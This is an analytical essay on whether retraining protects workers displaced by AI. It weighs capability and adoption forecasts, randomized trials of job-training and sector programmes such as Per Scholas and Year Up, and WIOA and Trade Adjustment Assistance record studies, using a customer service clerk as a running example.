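Writing for the International Monetary Fund in late 2023, Anton Korinek described three scenarios to plan for. In the first, within five years, or by 2028, AI can do everything people can do. In the second, this takes 20 years, and in the third, AI remains an ordinary technology. The first would leave a 45-year-old clerk almost no time to benefit from a new skill, while the second would give her until close to retirement.

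Employers have automated work more slowly than they predicted. In the World Economic Forum's 2020 survey, they estimated that machines did 33 percent of business tasks and expected 47 percent by 2025. In 2023, they put the figure at 34 percent and lowered their forecast to 42 percent by 2027. The Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* surveyed more than 1,000 employers, who expected 39 percent of workers' core skills to change by 2030, down from 44 percent over five years in the 2023 survey. They expected 59 of every 100 workers to need training by 2030, and thought 11 of those 59 probably wouldn't get it.

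These surveys record managers' guesses, most of them made before AI agents could do much office work. Even so, the employers overestimated how quickly they would automate their own work, whereas Cotra, who was forecasting capabilities, underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

### Whether adoption or capability sets the pace

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan would expect such a contrast. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will determine how fast it affects society. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

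Before AI can take over the support desk, for example, the clerk's employer has to give it access to customer accounts, write down rules that only the staff know, decide who pays when it makes a mistake and persuade managers to give up a system that works. A better model speeds up few of these steps. If these steps together take three years, a technician hired today has at least three years of work, however well AI scores on benchmarks.

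However, AI may speed up its own development enough to outweigh such delays. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as before, and attributes most of the acceleration to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusion.

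Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress would take about ten times as much research labour. Capabilities depend on computing power as well as methods, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because researchers have already made the easier discoveries. That is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report. If this speed-up keeps compounding, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year.

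The compounding is the doubtful step. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but he thinks runaway acceleration is far from inevitable because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress. Even without runaway acceleration, if the pace doubled once more, so that the horizon doubled every 1.8 months instead of every 3.6, the horizon would grow 47-fold during the clerk's ten months of training instead of about sevenfold.

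The two sides also disagree about *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI research accelerates until it produces superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks events are several months ahead of the scenario because AI is already speeding up AI research. Naam argues that the scenario overstates the length of task AI can do in practice by a factor of more than 100. Both could be right, because an AI company has unusual advantages in automating its own research. The work is mostly done on computers, the results are often measurable, and the staff know the models better than anyone, none of which is true of a hospital or a town's plumbing firm.

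How quickly AI spreads depends largely on whether it can also do the work of fitting itself into a company. A chatbot that needs a new computer system and retrained staff will spread slowly. An agent that uses the existing software, reads old support requests to learn the company's habits and asks a manager when it is unsure might need little reorganisation. ORGWorld tests something close to this, and even the best model fails on nearly a third of the days.

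Slow adoption of AI helps job seekers less than people who already have jobs, because employers can cut hiring before they reorganise any work, as the payroll records suggest they have. Someone still on a course may therefore have only until managers change their expectations of AI, which can be a short time.

### What this means for choosing a course

How long higher pay lasts depends on three periods. With c for the months until AI can do the new job's main tasks reliably, a for the months employers then take to use it, and T for training time, the worker has

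c + a − T

months of higher pay. Suppose c is 12 months and the clerk needs ten. If employers adopt the AI within six months, she has eight months of higher pay, and if they take three years, she has 38. A tutor that cuts her training time to seven months adds three months in either case.

At the 3 percent discount rate used earlier, a $13,000 course that raises pay by $5,000 a year takes about 32 months to pay for itself. It recoups its cost if adoption is slow but falls far short if adoption is fast, with or without the tutor. An average course that raises pay by only $1,000 a year doesn't pay for itself in either case. The worker's choice of course and how fast her employer adopts AI matter more here than how quickly she learns.

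Nobody can give reliable values for c and a. Capability tests are better at indicating which skills will become obsolete first than when that will happen. AI is likely to take over work soonest if it is done entirely on a screen, comes with clear instructions and has an answer that a computer can check, such as resetting accounts or diagnosing standard network faults. It will likely take longer to replace a technician who visits a dental practice to find out why the X-ray machine no longer connects to the patient records, because someone has to inspect the equipment, question the staff and decide whether it is safe to carry on.

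The clerk could therefore ask what new technicians do in their first year. If they mostly reset passwords, the course prepares her for the part of the job most likely to disappear, even if experienced technicians remain in demand. A nursing aide's tasks look safer from AI, but that doesn't make the job well paid, and other displaced workers may train as aides for the same reason.

The ranking could also change. Judgement tasks went from clearly out of reach to borderline in about a year, and machines that could do physical work cheaply would remove plumbers' main protection. On current evidence, a screen-based skill learned in 2027 might raise pay for less than a year or for more than ten years. A worker who would face serious financial hardship after a wrong choice has good reason to prefer a course that pays for itself within two or three years, or one that an employer helps pay for.

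## Randomized trials of retraining programmes

The average American training programme has not paid for itself nearly that quickly. The broadest evidence comes from *An Evidence Review of Worker Retraining* (August 2026), which combines 56 randomized trials from the United States and also considers experiments from Europe. David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff, an economist at Anthropic, wrote the review, and Anthropic published it.

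### The average of 56 trials

The American trials date from 1973 onwards and yield 146 estimates of programmes' effects, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *The Programs That Work Screen Out Four in Five Applicants* (2026), an article on a machine-written news site. Roodman and Massenkoff looked at stand-alone job training and left out apprenticeships, community colleges and vocational courses in high schools. Most of the trainees were young or had low incomes, Workshift reports. These limits matter because many adults retrain at colleges. Leung and Pei found that unemployed people in Ohio who enrolled in college earned more, and they describe training programmes as one narrow way for the unemployed to gain skills.

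According to Anthropic, being offered a place raises a person's chance of having a job by two to three percentage points. Earnings rise by an average of $1,000 a year, the figure used in the payback calculation, at a cost of about $13,000. Workshift gives slightly lower averages from the same review, 2 points and $800. Higher tax receipts and lower benefit payments recover more than half of what the government spends. Once the trainees' own gains are included, the programmes roughly break even.

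An average like this depends on how analysts weight the trials. Suppose a trial with thousands of participants finds a gain of $600 with a standard error of $200, and a small trial of a different programme finds $4,000 with a standard error of $1,000. The plain average is $2,300. Weighting each result by its precision, a common method, gives the large trial 25 times as much influence and lowers the average to about $730. Analysts who believe the two programmes really differ use weights between these extremes. None of these averages is a good prediction of how much either programme would help its next applicant.

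Anthropic has an interest in the subject because its products may cause job losses, and retraining is the most popular policy for dealing with them. A favourable finding on retraining would have suited the company better than the one it published. Anthropic's model Claude Opus extracted each programme's features and results from the studies, according to Workshift. A model could, for example, record the gain per person who attended as the gain per person offered a place, which would make a programme with many absentees look much better than it was.

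Other reviews suggest that any such errors did not distort the average much. *The Effectiveness of Adult Retraining* (2022) covers 40 programmes for unemployed workers and finds that the chance of getting a job rose by 2.6 percentage points and wages rose by 0.08 standard deviations. Shiferaw, Dolfin and Streke (2024) combined more than 1,800 estimates from 191 evaluations of programmes for low-income people in the United States and Canada, and also found modest average effects. The reviews are not independent, since they probably share some trials, but different teams using different selection rules reached similar conclusions.

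### Two large federal trials

The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) governed most federal training for low-income Americans in the 1980s and 1990s. Between 1987 and 1989, researchers randomly assigned about 20,000 applicants at 16 local programmes. Two-thirds could receive JTPA services, and the programmes turned the others away for 18 months. Before the lottery, staff had recommended one of three kinds of help for each applicant: classroom training, on-the-job training or job-search help, or a mix of other services.

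The researchers followed earnings for 30 months. Women whom staff had recommended for classroom training gained $630 over the period, or about $21 a month, which is small enough to be due to chance, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Review of Recent Pilot, Demonstration, Research, and Evaluation Initiatives* (2003). Women in the "other services" group gained $3,949, which is statistically significant. Men gained $1,287 from classroom training, $2,109 from on-the-job training or job-search help, and $941 from other services, but none of these gains was statistically significant.

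Staff, rather than the lottery, decided which group each woman joined, so the trial does not establish that classrooms were the worst choice for women. Staff may have sent women with less work experience to the classroom and women who were nearly ready for a job elsewhere. The trial measured what each kind of help did for the people staff chose for it, and the results might have been different if staff had swapped the groups.

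Congress replaced JTPA with the Workforce Investment Act (WIA) in 1998, and later replaced that with WIOA, the present law. Between 2011 and 2013, the WIA evaluation split nearly 36,000 jobseekers from 28 randomly selected local areas into three groups. The first could use only basic services, such as job listings. The second could also get individual help from staff, including career counselling and skills assessments. The third could get all of this plus funding for training. Over 30 months, access to individual help raised earnings, but adding access to training funds did not raise them further.

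Neither trial shows that learning a trade is worthless, because people in the comparison groups could train elsewhere. Suppose training raises a person's pay by $2,000 a year. If 60 percent of the people offered a funded place train, and 40 percent of the comparison group find another course, the offer raises the share who train by only 20 percentage points and average pay by only $400 a year. The $400 figure is the right one for a government deciding whether to fund more places, but it is much too low for someone choosing between a course and no course. AI tutors could make this problem worse in future trials. If everyone in the comparison group has a capable tutor on their phone, a funded course will add less, even if people are learning more.

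Timing also counted against training in the WIA evaluation. Someone who spent a year finding and completing a course gave up some pay while studying and had only 18 months left in the study to earn more. Trainees mostly chose their own courses, using a kind of voucher, so they did not necessarily have a job lined up when they finished.

Workshift mentions another disappointing large-scale result, from Job Corps, a federal programme for young people. Roodman and Massenkoff cite an evaluation that found essentially no effect. Poor results from large public programmes matter more because a few smaller programmes have done better.

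### What sector programmes do differently

Per Scholas, a nonprofit that began in the Bronx, trains people for jobs in information technology. The customer service clerk who wants to move into computer support is close to its usual applicant, though she earned more than most of them. She would first have to pass a selection process that, according to The Stochastic Parrot, admits only about one applicant in five. She would then have 15 weeks of technical training. Local employers help design the course, according to Social Programs That Work, so it should cover what they want from a new technician. Staff would also help her write a CV and practise interviews, then look for a job for her among employers they already know.

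Two randomized trials with 1,143 people in total have tested the Per Scholas training programme. Social Programs That Work's *Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025) reports that the programme raised earnings by about 15 percent, over two years in the first trial and over ten years in the second.

Year Up is a longer programme for people aged 18 to 24 who have finished high school but are neither studying nor working full-time. Over a year, it prepares them for jobs in information technology and financial services. Participants take classes and then do an internship with a company, which can assess them at length before deciding whether to hire them. In a trial of 2,544 people at eight sites, Year Up raised earnings in the seventh year by 30 percent, or $8,251, according to Social Programs That Work.

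Project QUEST, in San Antonio, Texas, mostly leaves the teaching to community colleges. It helps adults with low incomes pay for courses in fields short of workers, especially healthcare, and its counsellors meet them regularly until they finish. Its graduates wait longer for higher pay because a nursing qualification takes much longer than 15 weeks. In a trial with about 400 people, the gain in pay was roughly $5,000 a year by the sixth year. A few sector programmes have raised pay by as much as $10,000 a year, according to Workshift.

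People who can pass the screening would probably do well anyway, but this doesn't explain the gains, because the researchers held the lotteries after the screening and the comparison groups had passed it too. The gains therefore come from what the programmes did afterwards. Selection does limit who the results apply to, since a trial of the one applicant in five who gets in provides little evidence of what the same course would do for the other four.

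J-PAL (2022), a research centre that specialises in randomized trials, attributes the gains largely to workers getting higher-wage jobs. Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?* summarises a similar explanation from Lawrence Katz and colleagues, that the programmes teach certifiable, transferable skills and help people past barriers to well-paid industries. Some applicants may already have been able to do such jobs but had no way of convincing an employer. For them, an introduction from an organisation the employer trusts could help more than much of the course.

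Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, backs much of the favourable commentary on Per Scholas. It produces the Social Programs That Work reviews and also funded the long-term follow-ups of the second Per Scholas trial, as Social Programs That Work's *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025) discloses. This is a reason to rely more on the trial results than on the praise. The summary still rates the programme one step below the top, because both trials took place at one site in the Bronx.

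### Why copies often fail

The Center for Employment Training in San Jose, California, was an early model for sector programmes. It trained people in conditions like those of a workplace and had close ties to local employers. After it did well in trials, the federal government paid other organisations to copy it, but the copies failed at every site, according to The Stochastic Parrot.

In a later trial, WorkAdvance, four organisations applied the same sector model to different industries. Per Scholas, the most experienced, had large, consistent effects. Two others were new to sector training and had promising but uneven results, with larger gains for people who enrolled later. The fourth, St. Nicks Alliance, produced no gains. When the seven-year results came out, Arnold Ventures' *Workforce Training Programs That Deliver* reported that Per Scholas again stood out from the rest.

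The better results for later participants suggest that organisations learn to run these programmes through practice. Workshift reports that, according to Roodman and Massenkoff, it can take years to build relationships with employers and become good at following local demand for skills. A written curriculum doesn't include those relationships or that skill. Someone at Per Scholas may know which manager is about to hire and what went wrong with her last trainee, but a new organisation in another city has to find out such things about its own local employers.

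The Year Up trial is evidence that a sector programme can work in more than one location. Straight Talk on Evidence describes the programme's effects as remarkably robust across sites and groups of participants. But one organisation ran all eight sites, so the trial tested whether Year Up could run its own programme at more sites, which is easier than having another organisation reproduce it from a manual. If governments want many more training places soon, expanding the organisations that already succeed looks more promising than paying new ones to imitate them.

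### How long the gains last

Trials with long follow-ups are the best evidence of how long trained skills paid before generative AI. These are the main results:

| Programme | Time since the lottery | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Average training programme | Year 2 | Employment up 2.8 points |
| Average training programme | Years 3 to 5 | Employment up 1.7 points |
| Per Scholas, first trial | Year 2 | Earnings up 32% ($4,663) |
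| Per Scholas, second trial | Year 3 | Earnings up 27% ($4,829) |
| Per Scholas, second trial | Average of ten years | Earnings up about 15% |
| Year Up | Year 7 | Earnings up 30% ($8,251) |

The averages for ordinary programmes come from The Stochastic Parrot's article on the review, and the early results for Per Scholas come from Straight Talk on Evidence.

In the average programme, the employment gain falls by about 40 percent between the second year and the later period. If it shrank at a constant rate from year two to year four, the midpoint of the later period, it would halve about every 2.8 years. By the payback rule, earnings gains need a half-life of almost 15 years for the average course to recover its cost. If they faded as fast as employment gains, an initial gain of $1,000 a year would be worth only about $3,600 in total at a 3 percent discount rate.

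However, the review's estimate of the lifetime earnings gain from these programmes is $14,146 in today's money, according to The Stochastic Parrot. A gain of $1,000 a year would have to last about 18 years without shrinking to be worth that much, and only a third of the total would come in the first five years. Earnings gains may last longer than employment gains, for instance if the comparison group eventually finds work but at lower pay. Even so, most of the $14,146 depends on what happens after year five, which is very hard to predict if AI is changing the jobs. The $60,319 estimate for sector programmes also depends on the distant future, though it leaves much more room for error.

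The effect on employment may also fade less than the averages suggest. Some trials stop after two years, so the programmes in the later average may differ from those in the earlier one. An international meta-analysis of programmes for the unemployed found instead that training had little effect at first and a larger one two or three years after the course ended.

Per Scholas's gains seem to have shrunk without disappearing. In the first trial, the gain was 32 percent in year two but averaged about 15 percent over both years, so there must have been almost no gain in year one. If the second trial began in the same way and reached 27 percent in year three, the gain must have averaged about 13 percent over the next seven years to give 15 percent over the decade. Technicians who trained there were therefore still well ahead for years after the course, although by less than at their peak. Year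 Up's participants were 30 percent ahead in year seven, long after much of the software they had learned must have changed.

A gain can fade even if the skill keeps its value. Trials measure the difference between two groups, which also shrinks when people in the comparison group take other courses or work their way up to similar jobs. A lasting gain is just as ambiguous. Year Up's participants may have used the original skills for two years, then kept their lead through the experience and contacts from their first good job. In that case, the lasting benefit was a better start to their careers, which AI could threaten by removing entry-level jobs even if the skills kept their value.

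The payback calculation is the same whatever ends a gain, and the best sector programmes had plenty of time to recover their costs. But nearly all of that time came before chatbots could do office work. Per Scholas enrolled people for its second trial between 2011 and 2013, and Year Up did so in 2013 and 2014. Both programmes prepare people for screen-based jobs, which AI now threatens more than most. Their record shows that a good course could raise earnings for a decade when technology changed at its old pace, but someone who starts the same course in 2027 can't count on the gains lasting that long.

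The evidence on whether gains last is less encouraging for displaced workers. *Can Displaced Labor be Retrained?* found that the yearly gains from Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for people who lose jobs to foreign trade, had disappeared after ten years, although the workers had gained about $50,000 in total by then.

### What an AI tutor could copy

The trials tested whole programmes, so they can't show how much of the gain came from the teaching. But the WorkAdvance organisations all offered technical training, and their results ranged from large gains to none, which suggests that software alone may not reproduce Per Scholas's results.

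An AI tutor could teach much of the 15 weeks of lessons and conduct practice job interviews. Researchers have already tested an AI tutor at Per Scholas.

AI is also well suited to updating the course. If an employer mentions that its technicians now supervise support software instead of answering calls, a developer with AI could have new exercises ready in days. But the developer needs that information from the employer first, and employers talk to Per Scholas because it has sent them good technicians before. AI could get some of this information from job advertisements, though they include only what employers write down.

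Placement is harder for an AI tutor to copy. When a programme recommends a graduate, it risks its reputation with an employer it will need again next year, so the employer has some reason to trust the recommendation. A chatbot that congratulates everyone who finishes has no comparable reputation at stake. An AI tutor could earn some trust by keeping reliable records of what each trainee can do, but employers would have to hire many people based on those records to find out whether they were accurate. An internship also requires a company to provide a desk, a supervisor and real work.

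AI tutoring may do the most good for the four in five applicants whom the best programmes turn away. Some of them probably lack reading or mathematics skills that an AI tutor could teach them cheaply in a few months, before they apply again. This might increase the number of people who can benefit from a sector programme, which matters more than shortening a 15-week course to ten weeks. But nobody knows whether these applicants would gain as much as the people who get in now. Programmes also reject people for reasons that lessons don't fix, such as a lack of childcare or little interest in the work.

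If Per Scholas halved the length of its course, it could train about twice as many people a year in the same classrooms, but it would have to find twice as many job openings for them. A programme whose gains come from getting people into scarce, well-paid jobs cannot grow much faster than the supply of those jobs.

### Retraining many people at once

Roodman and Massenkoff, quoted in Workshift, say it "seems doubtful that we currently have programs capable of meeting the moment". They write that the programmes' effects are so small that they "would not leave a dent in a persistently high unemployment rate".

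Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose AI puts ten million Americans out of work and the government offers all of them an average training programme. At $13,000 each, this costs $130 billion. If the programme raises their employment rate by 2.5 percentage points, 250,000 more people have jobs. In a labour force of about 170 million, that lowers the unemployment rate by about 0.15 percentage points. The effect could be smaller, because some trainees would take jobs that other unemployed people would have got.

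Sector programmes have larger effects but far fewer places. If a million displaced office workers applied to programmes as selective as Per Scholas, about 800,000 would not get in. The workforce researcher Rachel Lipson told Frueh that the United States also lacks a public funding system that can quickly start new programmes or expand successful ones. AEI's *Expanding economic opportunities through evidence based sector training* recommends providing stable and flexible funding, staying faithful to the original model and allowing enough time for results to appear. These recommendations are sensible, but a sudden wave of layoffs would leave little time to wait for results.

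A recession might not make training less effective, at least for the people who get it. CBS News, summarising the international meta-analysis, reports that programmes for the unemployed are more likely to show positive effects in a recession, possibly because people give up less by studying when jobs are scarce. It also reports that training helps the long-term unemployed more than most. But after past recessions, employers resumed hiring for much the same kinds of work. If AI permanently reduced the need for beginners, workers would finish their courses without such a recovery in hiring. Lipson warns, in a paper that Workshift describes, that training alone cannot make up for a fall in entry-level hiring.

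Roodman and Massenkoff nevertheless want governments and other funders to invest now. They mainly propose expanding one leading programme rapidly for a specific group of workers and measuring the results rigorously, according to Anthropic. Relationships with employers take years to build, so an organisation that waits for the layoffs will start too late. And if AI turns out to displace few people, they argue, nobody will regret having learned how best to help workers adapt. That is a good argument for a large experiment but a weaker one for relying on retraining as the main protection against mass unemployment, and they don't use it that way.

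### From low-income jobseekers to displaced professionals

The people in these trials earned very little, so even a large percentage gain left them with modest earnings. In the second Per Scholas trial, the third-year gain of $4,829, or 27 percent, implies that the comparison group earned about $17,900 that year and the trainees about $22,700. By the same calculation, Year Up's participants earned about $35,800 in year seven. These averages include people without jobs, and prices have risen since. Still, the customer service clerk already earns nearly $40,000 a year before retraining, at the median wage for her occupation.

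A course can therefore succeed in a trial and still leave a displaced worker poorer than she was before she lost her job. If the clerk loses her job and would otherwise find one paying $30,000, a programme that adds $5,000 brings her to $35,000. Researchers would rightly count this as a large effect because they compare her with people who did not take the course, but she would compare her new pay with her old salary. An accountant who used to earn $90,000 would need a much larger raise to get back to her old salary. According to Workshift, Roodman and Massenkoff caution that sector programmes weren't designed for skilled professionals like her, who might have to retrain for years to earn as much as before.

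Displaced workers also start with more work experience than the typical trainee. They have usually held a steady job, so employers may need less convincing that they will turn up on time, but employers in other industries often don't know what their experience is worth. AIR (2023), a review of programmes for displaced workers by the American Institutes for Research, suggests that they may need help translating existing skills to other occupations. An accountant who becomes an auditor of AI-produced accounts could keep much of her expertise and might need only a short course, whereas she would have to start almost from the beginning to become a nurse.

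Older workers are probably at a disadvantage in retraining. The meta-analysis that CBS News summarises finds smaller effects of training for them, and Year Up accepts nobody over 24. More encouragingly, WorkAdvance raised earnings among the long-term unemployed, some of whom must have had earlier careers. But no trial of Per Scholas, Year Up or Project QUEST was designed to test retraining for experienced professionals whose occupations are disappearing, and these professionals would be unwise to expect the same percentage gain on their much larger salaries.

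## Government records: where retrained workers end up and how many are reached

The sector programmes with the best trial results choose their trainees carefully. Many other Americans go through the ordinary WIOA system, whose records cover millions of people, including former clerks and cashiers. The system does not assign training at random, so researchers have to construct a comparison group afterwards. Two teams using these records have reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

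### Higher pay for trainees from exposed jobs

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, studied 1.9 million WIOA training spells between 2012 and 2024. They compared trainees with similar people who had asked for help but received only job search assistance. Among workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, training raised quarterly pay by about $900 before 2020 and by $2,900 from 2022 to 2024.

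The customer service clerk would be typical of this group. The Harvard Gazette (2025) lists customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks among the trainees' most common high-exposure occupations. Movers, industrial truck drivers and packagers were among the least exposed.

These figures come from a revised version of the study. In the August 2025 version, Hyman and colleagues had reported a smaller average gain and explained it differently:

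| | August 2025 version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Training spells | 1.6 million, 2012–2023 | 1.9 million, 2012–2024 |
| Gain for workers from exposed jobs | $1,470 a quarter on average | $900 before 2020, $2,900 in 2022–2024 |
| Gain for workers from less exposed jobs | Higher, but mostly from recent years | High throughout |
| Main explanation | Employers were short of staff | Workers moved to less exposed occupations |

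The new explanation matters more than the extra year of data because it affects whether the gain is likely to last. The gain should disappear when hiring slows if employers hired trainees only because they couldn't find anyone else, but it has a better chance of lasting if it came from trainees leaving work exposed to AI. These explanations are hard to separate because the labour market was unusually tight during part of the period when AI spread. In the August version, most trainees had moved to jobs at least as exposed as their old ones.

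According to the August version, Hyman and colleagues matched each trainee with one person who got only job search help, had left the programme in the same year, and came from the same broad occupational group and the same fifth of occupations by AI exposure. Among the people who met these conditions, they chose the one closest in age, sex, education, location and several other characteristics. Trainees and their matches had similar earnings before the programme.

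The two people in each pair may still have differed in ways the records don't show. Caseworkers decide who gets training, which Hyman and colleagues think makes the choice partly a matter of chance, but a caseworker may also favour people who seem likely to finish. Trainees were also more likely than the people they were paired with to have a job when they entered the programme. The final sample was small (108,215 pairs), mainly because local offices often don't record occupations.

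The size of the recent gain is another reason for caution. It is $2,900 a quarter, or $11,600 a year, which is more than the best sector programmes achieved in randomized trials. Those trials included people who did not attend the training in their averages, which lowered the results, but it would still be surprising if ordinary WIOA courses did better than Per Scholas. Some of the gain probably reflects differences between the people who got the training and those who didn't.

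Hyman and colleagues also measured pay only after people left the programme, and trainees stayed in it one or two quarters longer than their partners. The average trainee had earned about $10,000 a quarter before enrolling. If she would otherwise have worked for one of those extra quarters at her old pay, she would need about 11 quarters to recover the lost earnings with a gain of $900 a quarter, but fewer than four with a gain of $2,900. Leung and Pei's Ohio study measured earnings from enrolment, so it included such losses. This is partly why its results look less favourable, with two years of lower earnings before a gain of 6 percent.

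In the August version, trainees who aimed for occupations with high AI exposure gained $1,040 a quarter, 29 percent less than the $1,470 average for trainees from exposed jobs. Computer support is screen-based work, so the clerk might do better to train for something else. But the people in the study trained before AI agents could do much office work, and the difference may have changed since.

### Little movement away from routine work

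Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, used about 23 million WIOA records, mostly from 2017 to 2023. Jacobs works at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, an AI company. They scored each person's change in circumstances with an index:

index = 0.5 × W − 0.25 × C − 0.25 × M

W is the change in pay, C is the change in how much routine mental work the job involves, and M is the corresponding change for routine manual work. Each ranges from −1 to 1. If a worker's pay score rises by 0.2 and her score for routine mental work falls by 0.2, her index is 0.10 + 0.05, or 0.15. If her score for routine mental work rises by 0.2 instead, her index is 0.10 − 0.05, or 0.05.

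The average was 0.05, and nearly all of it came from pay. About 27 percent of participants stayed in the same occupation, and 45 percent returned to the same industry. Jacobs and Canedy conclude that WIOA works mainly as a second chance for people in difficulty and rarely makes them less vulnerable to automation.

However, only 4.5 percent of these participants received any training. Most of the others got services such as career advice and help finding vacancies, so the headline result is mainly about people who never retrained. Hyman and colleagues used people like these as their comparison group.

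Jacobs and Canedy found that 39 percent of trainees moved into jobs with less routine mental work, compared with 22 percent of the other participants. They call this a slight increase, but the trainees' share is nearly double. After training, 16 percent of trainees were heavy truck drivers, the largest single occupation, and 10 percent were registered or practical nurses. Customer service representatives fell from 4.2 to 3.2 percent of the group. These changes fit Hyman and colleagues' finding that trainees gained by moving to work that AI is less able to do.

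More than three-quarters of trainees earned more after the programme than before it, but this comparison overstates the training's effect because people often enrol just after their earnings have dropped. A cashier who usually earns $6,000 a quarter might lose half her hours and enrol while earning $3,000. If she later returns to $6,000, her pay will have doubled since she enrolled, but it will be no higher than usual. Jacobs and Canedy's trainees entered with about half the earnings of other participants, so many of them had a lot of room to recover.

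Occupations were missing from most of these records too. Jacobs and Canedy could calculate the full index for only about 1 percent of participants, or 230,000 people, and they adjusted the results to represent the whole group. They also had to leave out people with no earnings afterwards, who probably had the worst outcomes.

### What the two studies still disagree about

A job change can reduce AI exposure without making work less routine. If the clerk becomes a truck driver, she leaves a job that a language model could largely do for one that it can't, but driving may involve more routine manual work. Trainees' average score for routine manual work rose slightly, by 0.06. Jacobs and Canedy describe this as an improvement, but their formula subtracts the score, so the rise must mean that the work became more routine.

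Conversely, a warehouse packer who becomes a paralegal has less routine work but much higher AI exposure. Jacobs and Canedy acknowledge this but defend their measure, arguing that computers and machines, rather than generative AI, were automating jobs before 2023. They add that AI exposure doesn't show whether AI will help a worker or replace her. Routine work is therefore a reasonable measure for judging WIOA's past, but AI exposure is more useful to someone choosing a course now.

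Labour market conditions also affect the studies' results differently. Jacobs and Canedy mostly compare people with their own earlier situation, so a good year for hiring raises everyone's score. The share of participants with a positive index fell from 65 percent in the 2020 programme year to 48 percent in 2023. Hyman and colleagues found larger gains from training in roughly the same years, but they measured the difference between trainees and other jobseekers. If trainees' pay stays the same while the other group's falls by $1,000 a quarter, the measured gain from training rises by $1,000 a quarter.

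The remaining disagreement is about whether training raised pay at all. In an appendix, Jacobs and Canedy matched trainees with similar participants who had not trained, much as Hyman and colleagues did, and found that training lowered the index by 0.009, which is close to zero. Unlike Hyman and colleagues, they also matched on earlier pay, although earlier earnings turned out to be similar within Hyman and colleagues' pairs.

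Neither result is conclusive. Jacobs and Canedy estimated the effect on the whole index, so higher pay could have been offset by more routine work. Trainees also differed so much from other participants that the same person often had to serve as the comparison for several trainees, and Jacobs and Canedy call their estimates suggestive. The WIA evaluation used a lottery and found no extra earnings from access to training funds, but it predates 2020, so it can't show whether training has become more valuable since. Until a new trial tests that, the $2,900 is better treated as an upper estimate than as what a typical trainee can expect.

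Jacobs and Canedy's results for apprenticeships are more encouraging. About 71 percent of apprentices had a positive index, compared with 58 percent of people who received no training, and apprentices were still ahead by 0.038 after matching. Apprentices learn while working for an employer, so they don't have to find someone willing to hire a beginner afterward. But they were younger than other participants and more likely to have a job at the start, which may explain part of their success. Apprenticeships made up only about 1 percent of the training in these records.

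The share of participants with a positive index fell with age, from 65 percent among those aged 20 to 24 to 55 percent at 45 to 49 and 47 percent at 60 to 64. The calculation leaves out people who found no work, so the true decline may be steeper.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance over ten years

Both WIOA studies follow people for a year or less after the programme, which is too short to show how long a gain lasts. Longer records exist for Trade Adjustment Assistance, which pays to retrain workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade and extends their income support while they study.

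A national evaluation in 2012 compared the programme's participants with similar laid-off workers and found that participants were still earning less four years later. They had spent longer out of work while they trained, and many didn't make up the lost earnings afterwards. However, workers who could easily find another job had less reason to enrol, so the participants may have had worse prospects from the start.

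Benjamin Hyman, who later co-wrote the WIOA study, avoided this problem in *Can Displaced Labor be Retrained?*. Government investigators decide whether a group of laid-off workers qualifies for the programme, and some approve more cases than others. Groups are assigned to investigators largely by chance. Suppose strict investigators approve 60 percent of groups and lenient ones 80 percent, and workers with lenient investigators later earn $1,000 a year more on average. Only 20 percent of the workers with lenient investigators were approved because their investigator was lenient, so the average gain for those 20 percent is $1,000 divided by 0.2, or $5,000 a year.

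He found a total gain of about $50,000 before the effect faded out, an average of $5,000 a year over the ten years. His method gives stronger evidence than the 2012 comparison, but it measures the effect of the whole package, including the income support, so the courses may not account for all of the gain. These workers also trained before generative AI, and if their new skills had lost value twice as fast, they would have missed out on much of the $50,000.

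The programme has also tested wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a job that pays less than the old one. Jacobs and Canedy cite a 2024 study by Hyman and two colleagues, which found that wage insurance may get people back to work sooner and raise their long-run earnings. A clerk who can't afford six months without pay might find it more useful than a free course. But it doesn't teach her new skills, so her new job may still be exposed to AI.

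### How many people the system can train

About 200,000 people a year receive WIOA training vouchers, at a total cost of $500 million, according to Jacobs and Canedy. That is $2,500 per person. The 200,000 figure may be somewhat high, because their records contain about 1.08 million spells of training over eight programme years, or 135,000 a year. Hyman and colleagues' 1.9 million spells over 13 years average about 146,000 a year.

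To estimate how many people might need such help, *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) ranks occupations by AI exposure and by how well their workers could cope with losing their jobs. This adaptive capacity depends on workers' savings, their age, the number of jobs nearby and how well their skills transfer to other occupations. A 35-year-old lawyer with savings in a large city is highly exposed but would probably manage, while a 60-year-old office clerk with no savings in a small town is in a much worse position.

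There are two published counts of workers with high exposure and low adaptive capacity:

| | Working paper | Book chapter summary |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations covered | 356 | 300 |
| Highly exposed workers | 37.1 million | 34.7 million |
| With above-median adaptive capacity | 26.5 million | 23.9 million |
| With low adaptive capacity | 6.1 million | 3.3 million |

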